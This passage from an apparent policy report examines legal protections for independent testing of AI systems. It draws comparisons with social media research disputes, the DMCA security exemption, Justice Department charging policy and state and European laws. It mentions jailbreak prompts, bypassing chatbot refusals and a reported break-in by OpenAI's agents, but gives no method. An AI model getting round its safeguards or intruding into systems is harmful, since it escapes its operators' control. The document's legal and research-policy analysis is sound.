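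The same Act makes it an offense to possess an AI model that someone has optimized to make CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. A researcher who downloaded such a model to study it would be at risk even before generating an image. The UK government's factsheet on the measures, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), presents the testing defense as a way for approved organizations to keep these models for examination. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Wölfel, Valerius and Herbold (2026) warn that researchers in Germany who provide such a model to others may also be exposed to criminal liability.

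Under the British plan, the defense depends on the Home Secretary's authorization, so a charity could examine a product without the developer's invitation. But the defense covers criminal offenses and not breaches of contract, so the developer could still close the charity's account.

### What happened to social media research

Researchers who study social networks have had similar trouble for longer, and some of their losses are documented. In their memo, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre attribute a chilling effect on that research to liability under the CFAA and Section 1201. The best-known cases involve contracts and lost access at least as much as those laws.

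In 2020, researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The results went into a public database, the Ad Observatory. That October, Facebook sent a letter demanding that the researchers stop, because its terms forbade automated data collection. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut off their access to Facebook's own tools for studying the platform. Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who had been getting data through the project also lost access to it.

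Facebook said it had acted to protect privacy, in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest. So the law did not require the ban. The threatening letter had not stopped the work in the ten months before the ban, so the damage came from the loss of access.

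AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, recruited about 1,500 volunteers to study which pictures Instagram showed people. In 2021 Facebook, which owns Instagram, told the group that it was breaking the terms of service and, by AlgorithmWatch's account, threatened "more formal engagement" if the two sides could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch ended the project that July and deleted the data, saying it was too small to risk going to court against Facebook. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

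In this case, a named group abandoned a specific study because it feared a lawsuit. AI campaigners have not been able to produce a comparable example. The threat came from the terms of the contract, and the group dropped the study although nobody had filed a claim. The case also suggests that a small nonprofit may give in to a legal threat when a university team would carry on.

In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had broken its terms by scraping (automatically collecting) posts, and had violated the CFAA by using someone else's login to a data service. It sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X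 appealed. Few researchers could afford the eight months of litigation that it took to get the case dismissed.

The best tally of abandoned projects also concerns X. In November 2023, Reuters published results from a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends such work. Of the 151 projects researchers reported, 30 had been canceled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to another platform. The other 47 were continuing, some with less new data. More than two-thirds of the projects had been disrupted, although researchers with disrupted projects had more reason to respond.

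X caused most of this by ending free access to its data earlier that year and charging prices that many universities could not afford. But a majority of respondents also feared that X would sue them. The two causes probably added to each other, because the obvious alternative to free access was to scrape the site, and X had just sued a nonprofit for allegedly doing that.

The survey is a useful model for one on AI testing, because it asked about researchers' projects instead of their feelings and counted projects that had stopped separately from those that had moved. Its figures do not apply to AI, because a researcher studying rumors on X needs posts that the company holds, whereas someone testing a chatbot creates her data by asking it questions, usually through an API that she can afford. To disrupt as much research, an AI company would have to close researchers' accounts or raise its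 prices a great deal.

### Comparisons that could measure the effect

When a company adopts a safe harbor, the change in testing afterward can help show how much research legal fear had prevented. Suppose papers testing the company's hosted models rise from 40 in the year before to 70 in the year after, while papers testing similar companies without a safe harbor rise from 50 to 75, or by half, over the same period. The first company's total would probably have reached about 60 anyway, so the safe harbor might explain ten of its papers.

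Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the companies would have followed the same trend without the promise, which is doubtful in AI because a popular new model can attract much more testing by itself. Researchers using the method should check that the trends matched for several years before the promise and allow for the months between starting a study and publishing it.

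OpenAI's widening of its safe harbor in early 2024 is the obvious first case for studying whether fear of legal action limits testing. The evidence would be weak, because the new wording was ambiguous and many researchers may never have heard of it. If testing did not increase, fear may never have mattered much, or the promise may have been too vague to relieve it.

HackerOne's standard promise for AI research, available since January 2026, could provide a better test if enough companies adopt it at different times. Companies that had adopted it could then be compared with those that had not yet done so, and a single model launch would affect the results less. Someone would have to record when each company adopted the promise and what it opened to testing. But because companies choose whether to adopt it, those that welcome outsiders may do so first, and researchers may already have felt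 safe with them.

The total number of papers may also be the wrong thing to count. If Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre are right, a safe harbor should bring in testers without company connections. If testers have been choosing less sensitive subjects, it should also lead to more work on images and other sensitive output. Either change would be good evidence that legal risk had affected research, even if the total stayed level. Funders could help by comparing the hosted-model studies they paid for with what the researchers published, which would reveal some of the projects that changed or were dropped.

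Two official decisions could help separate the law's effect on testing from that of company control. The US Copyright Office's opinion of October 2024 made Section 1201 look less threatening but left companies free to ban testers. If fear of that statute was deterring researchers, those who knew about the opinion should have become more willing to test. Britain's testing defense, once it operates, will remove a criminal threat without changing any company's terms. The British government could publish how many organizations it authorizes, how many flaws they find that lawful substitutes had missed, and how often a developer blocks their testing.

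A company could find out most clearly whether protection changes what researchers study and publish by running an experiment. Anthropic, for example, could extend the label it puts on some approved accounts to a random half of the researchers who receive its free credits. A year later, an outside group could compare what the two groups had studied and published. Because chance would decide who got the protection, a large difference would be hard to attribute to anything else. The experiment would still leave out researchers who were too worried to apply for the credits.

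## How far security researchers are a fair comparison

People who want a safe harbor for AI testing often point to security researchers, who won their first broad federal protection in 2015. The comparison is fair for some kinds of AI testing. The campaigners are most concerned about testing a company's hosted system without its permission, and the comparison is weakest there because security researchers also have little protection when they do this.

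### How the Section 1201 exemption grew

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 includes a permanent exception for security testing, Section 1201(j). Lawmakers worried that the Act's ban on breaking digital locks "could be construed to inhibit legitimate forms of security testing", as the Center for Democracy and Technology later reminded the Copyright Office (CDT, 2018). But the exception applies only when the computer's owner or operator has agreed to the test, which leaves out much independent work.

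Legal risk delayed the disclosure of security research in two cases. In 2001 the recording industry's trade association warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that he might face legal action if he presented a paper on defeating music copy protection. He withdrew it from one conference, went to court, and presented it at another conference that summer. In 2005 Felten and his student Alex Halderman found security flaws in the copy protection on Sony BMG's music CDs, but did not disclose them for weeks while they consulted lawyers. The next year the Librarian of Congress granted a narrow exemption for research on such discs.

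The government then published a rule with a much broader exemption in the Federal Register (2015). It covered consumer devices, voting machines, cars and other land vehicles, and medical implants that no patient was using. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, test it in a controlled environment and break no other law. Except with voting machines, they also had to wait a year before starting. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Food and Drug Administration raised concerns about tampering with the medical devices it regulates, but the NTIA supported letting researchers test them.

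Felten and Halderman returned in the next round with help from TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado. TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* credits them and CDT with helping to secure the changes of October 2018. The new rule (Federal Register, 2018) dropped the list of permitted devices and let researchers test other people's computers and networks if the owner or operator agreed.

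Until 2021, a researcher who broke any other law while testing also lost the DMCA exemption for security research, and so could be liable under the DMCA as well. The Librarian of Congress removed that condition in 2021, but the exemption still gives researchers no defense under other laws. The current text, at 37 C.F.R. 201.40(b)(18), states that the exemption is not a safe harbor from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

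The exemption for security research will probably last until October 2030. On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Renewal takes far less evidence than a new request. The petitioner explains the continuing need on a short form and swears that nothing important has changed, which is normally enough unless someone objects with good reason. Gayed reports that medical device repair lost access to this simpler process after manufacturers opposed it with sworn statements from their executives. AI testers have no exemption to renew, so they would have to make a new request and prove their whole case.

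### The evidence that won it

In their 2018 filing, Felten and Halderman spent about nine pages on how the limits of the 2015 exemption were harming lawful research. They argued separately that Section 1201 and those limits caused the harm, and attached a personal statement as evidence. CDT's filing listed the locks researchers had to get past, including encryption, digital signatures, and software that checks whether anyone has tampered with it.

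The AI researchers' case was weakest on two points where security researchers had clear evidence. In 2024 the AI researchers could not identify a lock that they needed to break, and the Register doubted that their methods counted as circumvention. Security researchers could point to plain examples of circumvention, such as decrypting the software in a car. They could also name people who had delayed or withdrawn particular findings, and give dates. The AI researchers had Tim Boucher's statement, but the Register thought the legal danger he described did not exist.

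Survey evidence probably does not explain why security researchers won an exemption and AI researchers did not, because the surveys that measured security researchers' fear of legal action all came after the 2015 exemption. Official support probably does not explain it either, since the Justice Department's computer crime section backed the security researchers in 2018 and the AI researchers in 2024. When the Copyright Office turned the AI researchers down, its official Suzy Wilson said the decision was no judgment on the value of their work, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog. A survey showing that half of all AI testers feared legal action would not have answered that objection.

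Even the security researchers got only part of what they wanted in 2018. The Copyright Office kept the requirement that devices be lawfully acquired, and it didn't drop the condition that research violate no other laws until 2021.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The full policy is in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2022), a chapter of the department's manual for prosecutors. The chapter protects testers in two ways, only one of which requires them to be doing security research.

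Under the research provision, a prosecutor should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The department took its definition of such research from the Register's 2021 recommendation. The researcher must be looking for, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability", must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to make the kind of system being studied, or its users, safer. The definition mentions online services as well as devices, so it could cover someone who tests a chatbot for a fault that exposes other people's conversations. A study of whether the chatbot gives women worse career advice would be hard to fit under it.

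Under the second protection, prosecutors may not charge someone with a crime only for breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public. One of the department's examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which is almost exactly what Wilson and Mislove planned to do in *Sandvig*. For prosecutors, the policy also largely settles the question the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren*. With a narrow exception, they may bring a charge of exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration, not just a contract, closed off part of the computer. A bias tester who bypasses a chatbot's refusals benefits from this as much as a security researcher does.

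Security researchers and people who test AI systems for bias face different legal risks once a company has told them to stay away. The Department of Justice regards a person as unauthorized after she receives and understands a clear written demand to stop. If two researchers receive such a demand and both come back with new accounts, the one looking for a security flaw can still ask the prosecutor to decline the case under the research provision, but the one measuring bias cannot. It is less clear whether an automated notice of account closure would count as a clear written demand.

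The bias tester's practical risk of prosecution is probably still low. Before charging anyone under the CFAA, a prosecutor must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section, which argued in 2024 for protecting research on harmful output. If the section advises against a charge of exceeding authorized access, the prosecutor needs approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring it.

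But neither kind of researcher can rely on the policy in court. It is guidance for prosecutors, and the department states that it creates no enforceable rights. A later administration could withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors, who can bring charges under state computer crime laws. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that companies can still sue under the CFAA. It also questions how much the policy changed prosecutors' practice. If they seldom charged honest researchers before 2022, the policy may have reduced researchers' fear of prosecution more than their actual risk of it.

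After the Copyright Office's 2024 decision, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the Justice Department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose flaws in AI systems. The department's published policy is still dated May 2022.

### Promises from the owners of ordinary software

A vulnerability disclosure policy can authorize certain testing, which neither the exemption nor the charging policy can do. Because the CFAA forbids access without authorization, this permission removes the basis for a claim by either a prosecutor or the organization itself, so the researcher doesn't need a special defense.

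Such policies became common partly because the US government adopted them. In September 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies and to promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. Under the order, each agency judged for itself whether a researcher had made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. AI researchers now object to much the same arrangement at Anthropic and Meta, so they face a problem that the security field had not solved.

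The main difficulty for AI testers is that these policies are too narrow. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that they generally exclude faults that are not security flaws, including faults in an algorithm's behavior. A company can therefore have an exemplary policy for its website but promise no protection to someone who finds that its chatbot discriminates. HackerOne's AI safe harbor is meant to fill that gap.

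The main protections in the United States compare as follows:

| Protection | A security flaw in an AI system | Biased or harmful output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201(j), permanent exception | Yes, with the owner's or operator's permission | No | Useless to an uninvited tester |
| Section 1201 exemption for security research | Yes, on a lawfully acquired device or with the operator's permission | No, unless the fault is also a security flaw | No defense under other laws |
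| Copyright Office's 2024 opinion on Section 1201 | Yes, for jailbreak prompts, new accounts and rate limits | Yes, for the same methods | Does not bind a court |
| Justice Department policy on good-faith research | Yes, including online services | Probably not | No enforceable right, and no effect on civil suits |
| Justice Department policy on terms of service | Yes | Yes | Ends when the company expressly withdraws permission |
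| Typical disclosure policy for software | Usually, if the system is in scope | Usually not | Binds only the organization that publishes it |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Yes | Yes, for much harmful output | Only at companies that adopt it |

Of these, only HackerOne's comes near to protecting a tester's account.

### Devices that researchers own, and servers that they don't

The Section 1201 exemption suits a researcher who buys a car or a voting machine and examines its software in her own laboratory. The manufacturer can threaten her, but it can't end the study by switching off her access. Nearly all the AI testers whose experiences campaigners cite were working on a company's servers. The exemption covers work on those servers only if the operator permits it, even when the tester is looking for a security flaw, so extending it to research on bias would not have helped Reid Southen or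 Boucher.

A security researcher who probes a bank's website without asking is a better match for the uninvited chatbot tester. She has no exemption to rely on, only the charging policy and perhaps a promise from the bank. If the bank blocks her, she has no right to get back in. The claim that AI testers lack what security researchers already have is therefore only partly true of hosted systems. For those systems, AI testers lack the research provision in the charging policy and a general custom of publishing promises that cover their kind of work.

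The comparison works best for software on a device. Suppose a phone stores its AI assistant in encrypted form. The exemption covers a researcher who decrypts the assistant to find out whether it leaks the owner's messages. If another researcher buys the same phone and decrypts the assistant to find out whether it ranks job applicants by race, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks Section 1201 probably still forbids it. Treating the two researchers differently is hard to defend. But nobody told the Copyright Office in 2024 of a researcher in the second position, so the unfairness may have affected very few people so far.

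In one respect, AI testers have a stronger claim to legal protection than security researchers. Someone who probes a live server may crash it or come across customers' records, which is why the security rules put so much weight on avoiding harm. Most bias testing carries no such risk, so a safe harbor for it could have less strict conditions.

Bias is harder to define than a security flaw. Specialists can usually agree that a fault lets an intruder into a system, but two competent researchers may disagree about whether a difference in a chatbot's answers is discrimination. A safe harbor that protected only people who found real bias would leave every tester unsure whether they were protected. Longpre and colleagues avoided this problem by proposing conditions on researchers' conduct rather than their findings, and the security rules work in much the same way.

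Security researchers have also had powerful companies on their side. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, describes a dispute over the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled goods. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the change in 2015, researchers realized that the wording could cover tools they used every day. Google and Facebook objected too, because the rules would have restricted their own testing and bug bounty programs. The department did not adopt the proposal as written, and negotiators later added exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. AI testers are in a weaker position when the companies best placed to support them are the ones whose terms they want to change.

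Developers may also have more to lose from a jailbreak than most software makers have from a bug. *Policy Pulse* reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models after concluding that someone had found a way to jailbreak them. Anthropic called it "a narrow potential jailbreak". Two weeks later the government let about a hundred organizations use one of the models again. A company that has seen this happen has good reason both to want reports early and in private and to dislike testers who publish.

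### Threats that continued after protection

Security researchers still receive legal threats more than a decade after the 2015 exemption. Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, computer scientists who were among the first to ask for the exemption, told the Copyright Office in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) that copyright holders' threats of litigation had continued to affect one of them in the previous three years, over research on voting systems. They also knew of software makers that had threatened journalists for reporting on security research.

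Their petition is a sworn statement, signed for them by their lawyer, and draws on personal experience, but it names no company and gives no dates. They also had to show that researchers still needed the exemption, and evidence of continuing threats helped their case. Doe and Whittaker's finding that about half of their respondents had received a legal threat also suggests that threats have continued, but the respondents were describing their whole careers, which for some may have begun long before 2015.

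No one has measured whether threats became rarer, and the 2017 and 2026 surveys differ too much to show whether they did. A useful comparison would count the threats each researcher received in one year before a change in the rules and one year after, and record which law the sender cited. If protection works, threats that cite Section 1201 should have fallen even if threats over contracts or defamation did not. Park and Thomas's interviewees named contract law far more often than either federal statute, which fits that pattern but could have other causes.

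Counting threats may also miss the exemption's main benefit. A company can still easily send a threatening letter, but the exemption changes what the researcher's lawyer can write back. Blaze and Bellovin say the exemption protects the Voting Village, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference where participants examine voting machines and regularly find flaws. The organizers intend to hold it every year if the exemption is renewed. Although it comes from people who favor the exemption, this is evidence that legal protection can sustain research while threats continue.

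### State AI laws without a safe harbor

Lawmakers writing new rules for AI have so far not protected outside researchers. In August 2026 disclose.io published *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a review of ten bills in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills mostly require large developers to publish safety plans, reduce catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None creates an offense that a researcher could commit, but none contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an advanced AI model.

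The review is mainly about people who use AI to test other systems, not people who test the AI. Its argument still matters to red-teamers because both groups send a model requests that look like attacks. Many of the bills list cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for. The developer then needs safeguards it can describe to regulators. Since it often can't tell a researcher from a criminal, it may refuse both. The bills encourage it to tighten its filters but not to check whether the user had permission.

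Michigan's bill could still affect ordinary security testing, according to disclose.io, even though it concerns events that cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary test comes close. The group argues that a filter acts on what a model could help someone do, before anyone knows how much damage would follow. A draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, partly supports this argument. It acknowledges that a developer may struggle to separate security research from misuse "without additional context", and its suggested safeguards include request filters and early access for verified organizations. Independent researchers are the least likely to pass that kind of verification.

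disclose.io is open about the weak point, which is that no bill orders a developer to filter prompts and the idea that state law will make filters stricter is an inference. Its best example shows that filters already get in the way. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, commercial models refused to help with the analysis, and its staff had to use a downloadable model on their own machines. But by disclose.io's own account the filters were there before most of these measures, so the episode can't show what the laws will add. Someone could test the prediction by sending the same set of research requests to the main models before and after New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, although a new model released in between would complicate the result.

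Small changes in drafting could help. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond it, so a test that the system's owner has approved does not count. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends that other states copy this definition and add a sentence saying that developers need not restrict good-faith research on systems the user is allowed to test. Neither change would help someone who attacks the developer's own model without permission. NIST's draft comes closer to what AI testers want because it recommends that developers offer a safe harbor to outside safety researchers, but it is voluntary and was still a draft in August.

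### Laws in Germany, Britain and Portugal

Some European governments have gone further than the United States, or tried to, by writing protection for security researchers into criminal law. In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft that would have exempted people who enter a system to find a flaw and report it. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft did not become law before the election the following February. In Britain, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a defense for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act of 1990, which makes unauthorized access a crime whatever the motive.

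Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025, adopted in December 2025, added an exception for security researchers to the country's cybercrime law. A researcher who enters a system without permission escapes punishment if she is looking for vulnerabilities she did not create and wants no reward beyond her normal pay. She must do no more than the search requires and immediately report what she finds to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. She may not disrupt the service, trick people into giving her their passwords, or keep data she obtained for more than ten days after the owner fixes the flaw.

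This is closer to what AI campaigners need than anything in American law, because it protects uninvited testing of other people's servers and does not leave the decision to the company or a prosecutor. Someone who found a way to make a chatbot reveal other users' conversations would have a good claim to protection. It probably would not cover someone who found that the chatbot preferred male job applicants, since such a bias is not a vulnerability in the ordinary sense.
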